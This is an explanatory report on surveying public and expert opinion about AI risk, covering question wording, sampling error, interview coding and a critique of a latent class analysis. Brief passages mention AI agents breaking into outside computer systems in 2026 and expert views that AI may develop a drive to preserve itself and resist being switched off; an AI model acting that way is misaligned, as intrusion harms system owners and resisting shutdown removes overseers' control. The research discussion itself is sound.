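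Readers of a poll need to check whether "not sure" was an option. When it wasn't, according to the notes to Pew Research Center's (2026) US results, people who told a telephone interviewer they didn't know were counted as "no answer", along with those who refused. A tiny "no answer" figure from an online questionnaire may only mean that respondents had to click something. In Politico's question about a pause, 22% of all adults didn't know, compared with 16% of voters on the right and 13% on the left. People outside those two groups, many of whom presumably didn't vote, must have said they didn't know much more often, and would be hard for a campaign to count on.

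Open questions guard better, because people can only name what they already have in mind. *British public perception of existential risks* (Elsey and Moss, 2024) asked 1,452 British adults to list the three things most likely to cause human extinction within 100 years. It compared their answers with a 2023 YouGov poll in which Britons chose up to three causes from a list.

| Cause | Named unprompted | Chosen from a list |
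| --- | --- | --- |
| Climate change | 58% | 38% |
| Nuclear weapons or war | 42% | 55% |
| Pandemics | 37% | 29% |
| Asteroids and other cosmic events | 25% | 20% |
| AI | 9% | 17% |

Most of Elsey and Moss's respondents gave three answers, while YouGov's seem to have chosen about two on average. The extra answers should have raised every figure in the unprompted column, but the figure for AI was about half as high. The figure for nuclear weapons was also lower, but many people just wrote "war", which Elsey and Moss counted separately. Perhaps people find AI plausible as a cause only once they see it on a list, or they thought of it but left it out for fear of looking silly.

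To check whether people were embarrassed to admit they worried about AI, Rethink Priorities asked respondents to its 2023 poll to guess what percentage of others thought extinction from AI within 10 years was at least moderately likely. The average guess was 18% and the median was 13%, while 9% said they thought so themselves. Some people may have been hiding their own view, or they may just have been bad at guessing.

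Asking for a percentage doesn't remove the problem. Elsey and Moss cite an earlier survey in which the median American put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 15%, while the most common answer was about 1%. Either number alone would mislead, so pollsters should publish the whole distribution.

### Question order and sponsorship

Almost anyone who has just answered ten questions about rogue AI will be more likely to name AI as a major threat in the eleventh. The safest order is to start with open questions about the country's problems, then ask about general feelings about AI, and ask about specific harms last. If a question lists several harms, the survey software should shuffle them for each respondent.

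The order of the questions can also show which way a result is likely to be wrong. Rethink Priorities asked about extinction from AI before it asked for the most likely cause of extinction. If the earlier questions had any effect, they probably raised the share of people who answered AI, so the 4% may be too high.

A group can test for order effects by splitting its sample, but the test needs a large sample. With 1,000 respondents in each half, the difference between the halves has a margin of error of about ±4.4 percentage points, so a smaller effect could easily go unnoticed.

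Advocacy organisations pay for many AI polls, and they have a reason to choose questions that favour their cause and publish only the results that help it. But an advocacy sponsor doesn't prove that a poll is biased. Demand Progress found that 76% of adults wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release, and Quinnipiac, which has no campaign to run, found 86% support for independent safety standards even if they slowed development. Readers can judge a poll better if they have the full questionnaire, the results of every question and the name of whoever paid. Similar names can mislead them. GZERO Media notes that Public First has no connection with Public First Action, a political group backed by the AI company Anthropic.

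Leading questions can mislead journalists, but a group that polls for its own use has even more reason to avoid them, because they will also make it overestimate how many letters to expect.

### Probability panels and opt-in panels

A probability panel recruits people at random, for example from a list of addresses, so that researchers know each person's chance of selection. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used one to survey 1,330 US adults. Fox News also sampled at random, but for a single poll, drawing names from a national voter file. An opt-in panel consists of people who sign up to take surveys, usually for small payments. Rethink Priorities recruited through Prolific, an online service of this kind, as did Elsey and Moss.

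Pollsters correct an unrepresentative sample by weighting, which means counting some respondents more than others so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age and education. Rethink Priorities used a more elaborate method, estimating how each kind of person would answer and then combining the estimates according to how common each kind is in the population.

Both methods correct only for traits that the pollster has measured. Suppose 20% of the public use chatbots every day and 40% of those users worry about AI, compared with 60% of everyone else. The true share of worried people is 56%. If 40% of an opt-in panel use chatbots every day, the panel will show 52%, and a larger sample won't fix the error. Weighting by age won't either, unless age explains the difference in chatbot use. The risk of this error is greater for AI than for most subjects, because people who take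 surveys online for money may well use more technology than other people.

The usual margin of error doesn't include this kind of mistake. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), published by the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy organisation, surveyed 2,000 US adults. It describes them all as "randomly selected" and gives a margin of ±2.2 points, but it reached them through text messages and a panel. A random selection of a panel's members isn't a random sample of the country.

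Opt-in panels are cheaper and good enough for some purposes. A group can use one fairly safely to test which of two wordings produces more agreement, because both halves of its sample will have roughly the same bias. If it wants to claim that a certain share of the public is worried, it should use a probability panel. A group that can only afford an opt-in panel could copy a question such as Pew's on concern and excitement and compare its results with Pew's 52%, 9% and 37%. A gap of 15 points would be a clear warning, though a close match wouldn't prove that the other answers were right.

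### Sampling error in a small segment

Even a perfect random sample varies by chance. At 95% confidence, the margin of error for a share *p* among *n* people is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

The margin of error is widest when *p* is 50%, so pollsters normally quote the margin for that case. For a survey of 2,140 people, it is about ±2.1 points. A segment that makes up 10% of the sample has only 214 people, so its margin is about ±6.7 points.

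Weighting widens the margin of error, because an answer that counts double also adds double the chance error. The design effect measures this loss of precision. With a design effect of 1.35, 214 people provide only as much information as 159 would without weights, and the margin is multiplied by the square root of 1.35, to about ±8 percentage points. If half of the respondents in the segment say they would write to their legislator, the true figure for the segment could be anywhere from 42% to 58%.

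Not every pollster includes the design effect in its margin of error. Public First's stated margin of ±2.2 points is what the formula gives for 2,064 people before weighting. AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports ±2.1 points for 3,969 likely voters, where the formula would give ±1.6, so the institute evidently allowed for a design effect of about 1.8. Public First's real margin would be about ±2.8 points if its design effect were similar to the 1.68 that Annenberg publishes for its own survey.

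The difference between two segments has a larger margin of error than the result for either one. If each segment has 214 people and the design effect is 1.35, the margin for the difference is about ±11 points. An advocacy group that found 50% support for its policy proposal in one segment and 58% in the other would have no good reason to treat them differently.

An advocacy group would need to survey about 8,100 people to get about 810 in a 10% segment and bring that segment's margin of error down to ±4 points. Few groups can afford that. A group also can't simply recruit extra members of the segment, because it only learns who belongs after analysing the answers. A group with 2,140 respondents would usually do better to look for a few large segments than for ten small ones.

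## Finding out why people worry, and why others do not

A poll can show that a third of US adults see a high risk of human extinction from AI, but not why, because respondents can only choose among answers the pollster thought of. To learn people's reasons, researchers have to let them answer in their own words and then find a way to count what they said.

An open-ended survey question can collect a sentence or two each from hundreds of people. An interview takes an hour per person, but the interviewer can ask what an answer meant. In a focus group, six to ten people discuss the subject, which gives an advocacy group a good idea of the objections its supporters will hear from their friends. But one confident participant can sway the rest, so focus groups are a poor guide to what people think in private.

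These methods are most useful when they turn up an answer that no pollster would have listed. In interviews for *Secondary Stakeholders in AI* (2025), several AI activists said they had become active after frustrating experiences as AI workers. A questionnaire that listed harms from job losses to extinction would have missed this. The drawback is that somebody has to read every answer, which is why Rethink Priorities left an open question about the causes of extinction out of a large survey.

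### How to run the interviews

Suppose an advocacy group can conduct 30 interviews. It should first run a short poll that asks about concern and past action, then use the answers to invite ten worried people who have acted, ten worried people who have done nothing, and ten people who aren't worried. If it advertised for people who want to talk about AI, it would mostly get enthusiasts and people who are already alarmed. Comparing the two worried groups is especially valuable, because the level of worry alone can't explain why only one of them acted.

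The interviewer should ask for a story, starting with a question like "When do you first remember feeling uneasy about AI?", then ask what happened next and whom the person talked to. This is better than starting with "Why does AI worry you?", because most people can produce a respectable argument on demand, whether or not it had anything to do with their worry. PauseAI's *About Us* says that the group's founder, Joep Meindertsma, put his job on hold because he could no longer ignore the existential risks from AI. A good interviewer would ask him what he had been reading in the months before, and why he could still ignore the risks a year earlier.

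Researchers then code the answers, which means labelling each one with the themes it contains. Two coders read a few dozen answers and write a definition of each theme. Then each coder labels the whole set without seeing the other's labels. If they often disagree, the definitions are too vague.

Coders will sometimes agree by luck, so researchers use a measure called Cohen's kappa to correct for it. If *A* is the share of answers on which the coders agree and *C* is the share on which they would agree by chance,

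κ = (*A* − *C*) / (1 − *C*)

Suppose two coders look for worries about jobs in 100 answers. Both find the theme in 20 answers and neither finds it in 65. The first coder alone finds it in 10, and the second alone in 5. They agree on 85% of the answers. But the first coder used the label 30 times and the second 25 times, so by chance both would apply it to 7.5% of answers (0.30 × 0.25) and both would withhold it from 52.5% (0.70 × 0.75), for a total of 60% agreement. They beat chance by 25 percentage points out of a possible 40, which gives a kappa of 0.25 / 0.40, or about 0.63. Many researchers would want at least 0.7 before relying on the count. The correction matters most for rare themes, because two coders who each labeled a random 5% of answers would still agree on more than 90% of all answers.

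Coders can also record how a person gets from one belief to the next. *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks speakers' arguments about AI risk into chains. For example, six speakers argued that people have no gut sense of the danger and have never seen an AI catastrophe, so they become complacent, and developers carry on without enough safeguards. Campaigners who know the chain can look for the step a listener rejects.

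Interviewers usually stop when new interviews add no new themes, but three interviews in a row without a new theme aren't enough. If one person in ten holds a view, there is a 73% chance (0.9³) that none of three people picked at random holds it, and a 35% chance that none of ten does. A group that interviews ten people at each level of concern should expect to find the common reasons and miss some of the rarer ones.

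Interviews can't show how common a theme is, either. *Big Picture AI Safety*, published by the research organisation FAR AI, reports on 17 interviews with AI safety experts from 2023 and early 2024. Seven of them accepted to some degree that an AI with goals different from its operators' could seize control of the world, and two rejected it. The other eight didn't necessarily doubt it, because the interviewer didn't raise every topic with everyone.

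### Why people rejected the extinction statement

In 2023 the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US research organisation, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside other risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Rethink Priorities polled Americans about the statement and found that most agreed. To understand those who didn't, it asked a new sample of 1,101 US adults from Prolific whether they agreed and why. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* analyses the answers of the 342 people who disagreed.

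One researcher coded the answers, then a second reviewed those labels and coded the answers again, so the second coding was not independent of the first. The study does not report how often the two researchers agreed. They counted only what people had written, so "AI is nothing to worry about" did not count as a denial that AI could cause extinction. One answer could have several labels.

| Reason for disagreeing | Share of the 342 |
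| --- | --- |
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI will not cause extinction | 23% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 22% |
| Humans will control AI | 9% |
| AI has benefits | 9% |
| AI is not intelligent, sentient or autonomous enough | 5% |
| The fear comes from science fiction | 3% |
| AI has no physical body | 1% (two people) |

The statement's wording probably led more people to cite other priorities. Many objected to the comparison with pandemics and nuclear war. "It's not nuclear war bad," one wrote. Someone who thinks that might still want strict rules on AI. But people also brought up climate change, which the statement doesn't mention, so the wording can't be the whole explanation.

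Many of those who said AI wasn't a threat yet seemed to think it obvious that the world could wait. One had written a paper in 1984 about how AI would destroy humanity, and pointed out that 39 years had passed. Another couldn't get Siri, Apple's voice assistant, to take dictation reliably. These judgements were based on what AI could do in 2023. They are probably the most outdated part of the study, because AI agents broke into outside computer systems in the summer of 2026.

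The study split respondents at the median age of 30, and the younger group was more likely to name other priorities (43% against 28%). Because of where the split falls, this gap doesn't show how students differ from pensioners. Rethink Priorities also looked at several demographic groupings without predicting which would matter, and wants a larger study to confirm the result.

Rethink Priorities warns that people may not know why they disagree and may make up a plausible reason afterwards. They may also have several reasons, and keep objecting after an advocate answers the one they wrote down. For example, people who think AI can only do what humans program it to do may be harder to persuade than they seem. Correcting this apparent factual mistake may change nothing if they had already dismissed AI risk for other reasons.

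Some reasons may never appear in the answers. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that people react badly to talk of extinction partly because they avoid reminders of death. If that was true of some of the 342, they probably would not have written it down. To find out whether a stated reason matters, a group has to answer it for some randomly chosen people and see whether they change their minds more often than the rest.

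### Who the committed are

Most people who plan AI safety campaigns are committed themselves, but good data on this group is scarce. The largest survey covers the effective altruism movement, many of whose members don't work on AI. Of the 2,078 respondents in 2024, 69% were men and 75% were white, and the median age was 31. About 70% placed themselves on the political left and under 5% on the right. Of those who named a university they had attended, about 30% named one of the world's top 25. The survey's organisers don't know how well the sample represents the movement, but suspect that less engaged members are less likely to respond.

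*Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) reports a survey focused more closely on people who work on AI risk. The respondents were about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. Most were under 30, and 84% were male. The post also gives a ratio of nine men to one woman, but 84% is closer to five to one. About 55% were politically progressive, and only four people called themselves conservative. The field may have changed since. MATS, a programme that trains AI safety researchers, responded that the sex ratio of people entering the field seemed to have shifted a lot recently.

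In February 2026 the organisers of a private summit for leaders in existential risk surveyed its attendees. The 59 who agreed to publication gave a median probability of 25% that humans would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100, and their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. Each could pick up to three kinds of work that most needed significantly more resources. Advocacy was among the most popular choices, and only 15% picked technical safety research. The questions covered forecasts and priorities, so the answers show little about the attendees' backgrounds or what first persuaded them to worry.

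It is much less clear how committed people first came across the issue and what convinced them. The median person in the effective altruism survey got involved in the movement at 24, but that isn't the same as starting to worry about AI. Some organisers have asked the right questions, but there seem to be no published figures that a campaign could rely on. *Your specific attitudes towards AI safety* describes a survey about where people first heard of AI safety, what they thought at the time and which arguments they now find convincing. A commenter on *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field building insights* mentions a survey of 70 people about, in effect, "what converted you", and offers to share the results privately.

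Nobody seems to have surveyed PauseAI's members or the people at its protests. *Go Mobilize*, which draws lessons for AI campaigners from the protests against genetically modified crops, also notes a lack of research on AI protest groups. PauseAI claims thousands of supporters and volunteers, and 300 people at its largest protest, in London. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* quotes PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, telling marchers in London in early 2026 that they had come with different concerns, including labour, democracy and art. That is plausible, but a speech is weak evidence of what the crowd thought. Interviewers could survey a march in an afternoon. If they approached everyone at a march of 300 and half answered, the margin of error would be under 6 percentage points, although people who refused might differ from those who answered.

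### Who answers surveys of the committed

The results of these surveys depend on where the organisers looked for people. Berg and colleagues recruited almost everyone through a post on LessWrong, a forum with many readers who worry about AI. They also promised to donate $40 to AI safety organisations for each eligible response, which would appeal most to people who already supported those organisations. Recruitment can also distort answers about how people first heard of the issue. If organisers advertise a survey on a YouTube channel about AI safety, and half of the respondents come from its audience, YouTube will seem better at drawing people to the issue than it is.

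Expert samples have the same problem. Everyone interviewed for *Big Picture AI Safety* already took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously. Nobody from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a historically influential group, was available, although many interviewees criticised the institute. One critic of the 2026 summit survey complained that the organisers had invited people partly because they agreed with a particular school of thought, and had given them memos to read. An organiser accepted the point about invitations but doubted that the memos had influenced the answers much.

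People committed to AI safety also influence each other. *Whose Safety?* (2026), a sharp critique of the AI safety field, cites research by Ahmed and colleagues that describes the field as a community with shared methods and overlapping funding. If 20 members give the same reason for worrying, they may all have learned it from the same essay.

### What AI researchers worry about

AI researchers make a useful contrast with people committed to AI safety, because they understand the technology but few of them work on its catastrophic risks. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) emailed 99,516 people who had written AI papers, on behalf of University College London (UCL), in June 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the 4,260 responses analysed came from 4.3% of those invited. Of these respondents,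 87% thought that AI's benefits outweighed or balanced its risks.

The survey asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and 3,718 people wrote a response. Sorting the answers with software didn't help, so one researcher on the UCL team coded a tenth of them by hand, and the team revised the categories before coding the rest. The most common worry was malicious use, at 11%, followed by misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). Only 3% named existential risk. O'Donovan and colleagues call this a corrective to the AI safety field's focus on long-term, speculative risks.

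The 3% depends heavily on how the coders defined the categories. Karanam, the main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped them. "Alignment and control" (4% of answers) and "disempowerment" (1%) were separate categories. Some of those answers belong with the 3% if existential risk includes a permanent loss of human control. Adding all of them would give about 8%, slightly more than the share who named jobs. The question also asked for only one worry, so it missed researchers who took extinction seriously but worried more about fake news.

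Field (2025) asked a different question in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* and got a very different number. 77% of the experts surveyed agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The two findings can both be true, just as voters can expect extinction from AI without ranking it among their top issues.

Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at a major machine-learning conference, and 111 replied. About two-thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% in AI safety. They rated their agreement with nine statements, and their answers formed two clusters of beliefs. In one, AI is a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that people can always switch off, and warnings of catastrophe are overstated. In the other, AI is an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself. Experts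 who leaned towards the tool view tended to want more powerful AI sooner.

Field also tested how well the experts knew some ideas from AI safety research. One was instrumental convergence, the prediction that AI systems with very different final goals will pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as staying switched on. Only 21% knew it well or fairly well, and 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name. (The paper's abstract wrongly gives 21% as the share who had heard of it.) Another was scalable oversight, or methods for supervising AI systems more capable than people. Of the experts who knew this idea well or fairly well, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others.

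These differences are weaker evidence than they appear. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that the risks are overstated was −0.23, so each accounts for only about 5% of the variation in the other. About 26 people knew scalable oversight well, so the 15% of them who agreed with the claim about switching AI off were about four people. The sample included about ten safety researchers, who presumably knew the term and mostly rejected the claim. If all ten were among the 26 and none agreed with it, four of the other 16 did, or 25%. With so few people, the gap between 25% and 41% could easily be chance.

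### Does familiarity cause concern?

Field suggests that some experts are sceptical more because they don't know the research than because they disagree with it. If so, advocates should explain the main ideas to more AI researchers. But knowing the research would also be correlated with worrying if worried people went looking for the research, or if something else caused both. For example, a researcher who thinks AGI will never arrive has little reason to worry about it or to read about controlling it. The UCL survey offers some support for this last explanation, since 5% of researchers who thought AGI inevitable worried most about existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who didn't think it inevitable.

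Field's survey included a small experiment on the question. Each expert read one of four short, randomly assigned passages. Three contained warnings about technology, and the fourth was a news article about AI that avoided existential risk. The warnings had no statistically significant effect on the experts' beliefs. However, only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 for each passage, so Field could easily have missed a modest effect. The experts also read for less than five minutes, which is a poor test of how months of getting to know a field would affect them.

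Familiarity alone evidently doesn't make people worry. Yann LeCun, one of the world's best-known AI researchers, has argued about these ideas in public for years, and Field cites him as someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at effectively zero. A group could learn more by measuring both knowledge and concern in the same researchers twice, a year apart. If familiarity causes concern, concern should grow more among those who knew more at the start. If worried people seek out the research, those who were more worried at the start should learn more.

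### Why the committed are a poor guide to persuading others

Advocates will naturally want to reuse the arguments that convinced them, even though those arguments may have failed with most of the other people who heard them. Suppose 100,000 people read an essay about human extinction from AI, and 100 of them join the cause. Another 10,000 people hear a talk about AI and children, and 40 of them join. In a survey of these 140 recruits, 71% would credit the essay, and the group might decide to print more copies. But the talk recruited four people in every thousand, and the essay only one. The survey wouldn't show this because it leaves out the 109,860 people who read the essay or heard the talk and didn't join.

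Even these rates apply only to the kinds of people who read the essay or came to the talk. If most of the essay's readers were young male graduates, like many of the committed, its success with them would be weak evidence of how retired voters in Maine would react.

People committed to AI safety can also be wrong about each other. Most of the alignment researchers surveyed by Berg and colleagues didn't expect AGI within five years, but they thought other researchers in the field generally did. If they can misjudge people who do the same work and read the same forums, they could easily misjudge people outside the field.

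Interviewing committed people is still an easy way to find messages to test. A group should also interview people who heard the same arguments and weren't persuaded, such as someone who came to one meeting and never returned. If they remember those arguments as far-fetched, the group should test at least one message that its own members find dull.

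## Sorting survey respondents into segments

If an advocacy group put only people with identical survey answers in the same segment, it would have too many segments to use. In August 2024, 5,255 US adults answered the same nine questions about AI and gave 3,197 different sets of answers. Some of those differences reflect real disagreement, but others mean little, since the same person might answer "very concerned" one day and "extremely concerned" the next.

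Latent class analysis is a statistical method that infers unobserved groups, called classes, from patterns of answers to several questions. Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) applied it to these 5,255 people in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*. The three researchers are civil engineers who mainly wanted to know whether people who worry about AI also worry about dangerous driving. But their study includes most of the steps an advocacy group would have to take, though the group should do a few of them differently.

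### Nine questions and four classes

The answers came from a survey of 5,410 adults on a probability panel. Rafe and colleagues left out the 155 who had skipped at least one of the nine questions. Six questions asked how concerned people were about particular harms, with these results in Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152* (2025):

| Harm | Extremely | Very | Somewhat | Not too or not at all |
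| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People using AI to impersonate others | 49% | 29% | 16% | 6% |
| Misuse of personal information | 40% | 30% | 23% | 7% |
| Inaccurate information | 34% | 32% | 26% | 7% |
| Less connection between people | 30% | 27% | 28% | 14% |
| Bias in AI's decisions | 29% | 26% | 30% | 14% |
| Job loss | 28% | 28% | 30% | 13% |

The other three questions had three possible answers each. On AI in daily life, 51% were more concerned than excited and 11% more excited than concerned. Most (63%) thought AI would never reach a point where they would trust it to make important decisions for them. On regulation, 58% worried more that the government would regulate AI too little than too much.

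From these answers, Rafe and colleagues identified four classes.

| Class | Share of adults | Typical answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Concerned Pragmatists | 42.8% | "Very concerned" about each harm; 68% would never trust AI with important decisions |
| Extreme Alarm | 29.1% | "Extremely concerned" about each harm; 79% would never trust AI with important decisions |
| Moderate Skeptics | 17.5% | "Somewhat concerned" about each harm; 46% would never trust AI with important decisions |
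| AI Ambivalent | 10.6% | Spread across the scale; 44% are more excited than concerned, and 38% expect to trust AI with important decisions one day |

Researchers choose the names of classes, and the names can be misleading. Depending on the harm, between 46% and 63% of the AI Ambivalent class were "not too" or "not at all" concerned, so "Mostly Unworried" would have been just as accurate. Another class, the Moderate Skeptics, is less sceptical of AI than either of the two larger classes.

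### The model

Latent class analysis infers groups of respondents from patterns in their answers to many questions. Suppose a town consists of two equally large groups. In one, 80% of people worry about jobs and 80% worry about privacy. In the other, 20% worry about each. Within each group, the two worries are unrelated. But in the town as a whole, 34% of people have both worries, compared with the 25% one would expect if the worries were unrelated. A pollster who knew only the town's totals could explain the extra 9 points by supposing that the town contained two groups.

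The model has two kinds of unknown numbers. One is the share of the population in each class, written πₖ for class *k*. The other is the probability that a member of class *k* gives a particular answer *y* to question *j*, written ρⱼₖ(*y*). The probability that a randomly chosen person gives the nine answers *y*₁ to *y*₉ is then

P(*y*₁, …, *y*₉) = Σₖ πₖ × ρ₁ₖ(*y*₁) × ρ₂ₖ(*y*₂) × … × ρ₉ₖ(*y*₉)

For each class, the formula multiplies the chance that the person belongs to it by the chance that a member would give each of the nine answers. The Σ adds up these products across all the classes.

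Multiplying the chances is correct only if a person's answers to different questions are independent within a class. Once we know that a woman belongs to the Extreme Alarm class, her answer about jobs should not help us predict her answer about privacy. Statisticians call this assumption local independence.

Each class requires 30 answer probabilities, four for each question with five answers (the fifth is whatever remains of 100%) and two for each question with three answers. A model with four classes therefore has 123 unknown numbers, made up of 120 answer probabilities and three class shares (the fourth is also a remainder).

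### Estimating the numbers

No formula gives these 123 numbers directly, so a computer starts with random values and improves them step by step. First it uses the current values to calculate the probability that each respondent belongs to each class. Then it recalculates the class shares and answer probabilities, counting a respondent with a 70% chance of being in Extreme Alarm as 0.7 of a person in that class. It repeats the two steps until the numbers stop changing. This procedure is called the expectation-maximisation algorithm. Most rounds make the respondents' actual answers more probable under the model, and none makes them less probable. The logarithm of that probability, called the log-likelihood, measures how well the model fits.

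The procedure can get stuck on values that no small change would improve, even though very different values would fit better. To guard against this, Rafe and colleagues began from 500 random starting points and ran the 50 most promising to the end. They later tried between 50 and 1,000 starting points and reached the same best fit every time. In *A systematic review of latent class analysis in psychology*, Sorgente, Caliciuri and colleagues (2025) found that 84% of the 313 analyses they examined did not report their starting values.

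### Assigning one respondent to a class

Bayes' theorem uses the model's numbers to give the probability that a person belongs to each class. The table below applies it to a woman who is extremely concerned about impersonation, is very concerned about job loss and would never trust AI with important decisions. A dagger (†) marks an illustrative number, and the other inputs come from Rafe and colleagues. With the illustrative numbers, the four classes together reproduce the Pew Research Center survey's overall results for these three answers, which were 49%, 28% and 63%.

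| | Concerned Pragmatists | Extreme Alarm | Moderate Skeptics | AI Ambivalent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Class share | 0.428 | 0.291 | 0.175 | 0.106 |
| Extremely concerned about impersonation | 0.40† | 0.944 | 0.15† | 0.17† |
| Very concerned about job loss | 0.48† | 0.15† | 0.12† | 0.10† |
| Would never trust AI with important decisions | 0.679 | 0.789 | 0.463 | 0.27† |
| Product of the four numbers | 0.0558 | 0.0325 | 0.0015 | 0.0005 |
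| Probability of membership | 61.8% | 36.0% | 1.6% | 0.5% |

The four products add up to 0.0903, and dividing each by this total gives the last row. The woman is probably a Concerned Pragmatist, but the chance that she belongs to Extreme Alarm is more than one in three. If she had said "extremely" instead of "very" about job loss, that chance would have been about 92%.

Nine answers usually give a clearer result than three. Rafe and colleagues assigned each person to the most likely class and estimated that these assignments were 89% accurate on average, ranging from 86% for Concerned Pragmatists to 95% for AI Ambivalent. But these estimates come from the model itself, so their reliability depends on how well its assumptions hold.

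### How many classes?

Researchers have to choose the number of classes themselves. They fit a model with one class, then two, then three, and compare the results. A larger model can always fit the same answers at least as well, so they need a score that penalises complexity. The most common is the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

BIC = −2ℓ + *p* ln(*n*)

Here ℓ is the log-likelihood, *p* is the number of parameters in the model and *n* is the number of respondents. A lower score is better. In this study each extra class added 31 parameters, which raised the penalty by 31 × ln(5,255), or about 266 points. A new class lowered the score only if it improved the fit by more than that.

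| Classes | Unknown numbers | Log-likelihood | BIC | Fall in BIC from adding the last class |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 30 | −56,904 | 114,064 | |
| 2 | 61 | −51,571 | 103,665 | 10,399 |
| 3 | 92 | −49,639 | 100,067 | 3,598 |
| 4 | 123 | −48,942 | 98,939 | 1,128 |
| 5 | 154 | −48,467 | 98,252 | 687 |
| 6 | 185 | −48,050 | 97,686 | 566 |
| 7 | 216 | −47,867 | 97,584 | 102 |

Researchers normally choose the model with the lowest BIC, but the BIC was still falling at seven classes, the most that Rafe and colleagues tried. They looked instead for an "elbow", the point after which extra classes help much less. They chose four classes because the fifth reduced the BIC by 39% less than the fourth had, and because the smallest class in the five-class model held only 1.5% of the sample, below the 5% that they required.

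That was a reasonable choice, but others were possible. Adding a fourth class improved the fit 69% less than adding a third, so a researcher looking for an elbow could have stopped at three. Adding a sixth helped nearly as much as adding a fifth, and only the seventh made little difference. The rule about small classes isn't firm either. Some of the guides that Sorgente and colleagues compared require 5% of the sample, but others require only 50 people, and a class with 1.5% of the 5,255 respondents would have about 79. Of the 313 analyses in their review, 54 kept a class below 5%.

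An advocacy group has a particular reason to look at a tiny class before discarding it, because 1.5% of US adults is about four million people, and people committed to the cause probably number far fewer. But 79 respondents are too few to describe with any confidence, and a class that small may just be a quirk in the data.

Other measures didn't settle the question. Statistical tests comparing each model with the next smaller one favoured the larger model every time. Entropy, a score from 0 to 1 for how clearly a model sorts people into classes, was 0.819 with four classes and 0.839 with five. Rafe and colleagues counted a value above 0.80 in favour of four classes, but the five-class model scored higher, and Sorgente and colleagues warn against using entropy to choose the number of classes.

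This kind of ambiguity is common. In *Family network typologies of adults with intellectual disability*, the BIC also fell with every added class, up to five. The statistical tests supported two classes over three, yet a meaningful fourth group appeared when the researchers fitted a four-class model. Sorgente and colleagues also found that studies with larger samples tended to report more classes. So the result doesn't show that there are exactly four kinds of American. The number of classes depends partly on how much detail is useful, and an advocacy group that can afford to write and test only two messages has little use for six segments.

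### Types of people or degrees of worry?

Three of the four classes match the answer options suspiciously well. For all six harms, Moderate Skeptics mostly said "somewhat", Concerned Pragmatists "very" and Extreme Alarm "extremely". Sorgente and colleagues describe a known problem, the salsa effect, in which the method splits people who differ only in degree into levels, like mild, medium and hot salsa. None of the analyses they reviewed mentioned it. In Rafe and colleagues' results, the share who would never trust AI with important decisions rises in the same order, from 46% to 68% to 79%, as it would if the classes were levels of a single attitude.

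The classes may also partly reflect how people answer surveys. The Extreme Alarm class gave the most severe ratings to all six driving hazards in the survey, such as speeding and drivers using their phones. Rafe and colleagues take this as support for the Cultural Theory of Risk, which holds that people's worldviews shape their fears across many subjects. But some respondents choose strong answers whatever the subject, which would produce the same pattern.

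Researchers could test for some of these habits with the existing data. According to Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 152 August 2024 Final Questionnaire* (2025), some respondents saw "extremely concerned" at the top of the list and others saw it at the bottom, and the survey software recorded which order each person saw. If people who saw it at the top were more likely to be in Extreme Alarm, some of them were probably picking the first answer. To detect a preference for strong words, researchers would have to check the same people's answers on unrelated subjects.

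The independence assumption also failed for 26 of the 36 pairs of questions. For example, people who worried more about privacy than others in their class might also have worried more about inaccurate information. Rafe and colleagues say that the failures formed two blocks, one among the six questions about harms and one among the other three, and attribute them largely to the format of the answers. But the blocks contain only 15 and three pairs, so at least eight of the failures must involve one question from each block, and a shared format can't explain those.

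Because of these failures, the assignments are probably less accurate than they appear. The calculation for the woman above treated her answers as independent within each class. If two worries are correlated even within a class, the calculation gave the second one too much weight. Adding classes can also account for some of the remaining correlation between answers, which may be why the BIC kept falling.

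Rafe and colleagues argue that the classes differ in the pattern of their concerns as well as the strength. Their best evidence is a comparison of AI with human drivers. Moderate Skeptics favoured human drivers most, averaging 2.64 on a four-point scale, against 2.42 for Extreme Alarm. If the classes were just levels of worry, Extreme Alarm should have scored highest. Rafe and colleagues attribute the result to Moderate Skeptics having the second-highest distrust of AI, but Moderate Skeptics rank third in their own figures.

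A coding error may be a simpler explanation for the driving result. The Pew Research Center asked whether AI would be better or worse at driving someone than a professional driver. Respondents could answer "better", "worse", "about the same" or "not sure". If Rafe and colleagues numbered these answers from 1 to 4 in that order, "not sure" would have counted as the strongest support for human drivers. Scored this way, the survey's published results average about 2.47, which matches the average of the study's four classes when weighted by size. Moderate Skeptics were often unsure on other questions, so they could have scored highest without favouring human drivers. The match could be a coincidence, because an evenly divided public would average 2.5 on a genuine four-point scale. But until somebody checks the coding, the driving result is weak evidence for distinct types.

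Rafe and colleagues also ran several robustness checks. When they dropped any one of the nine questions, the four classes reappeared, and no class's share of the sample changed by more than 8.5 percentage points. That was within their limit of 10 points, but a change of that size would be large for a class with only 10.6% of the sample. They also fitted separate models to Republicans and Democrats and compared the classes using Tucker's congruence coefficient, which is 1 for identical profiles. The overall coefficient was 0.96, but the lowest was 0.79, below their threshold of 0.85.

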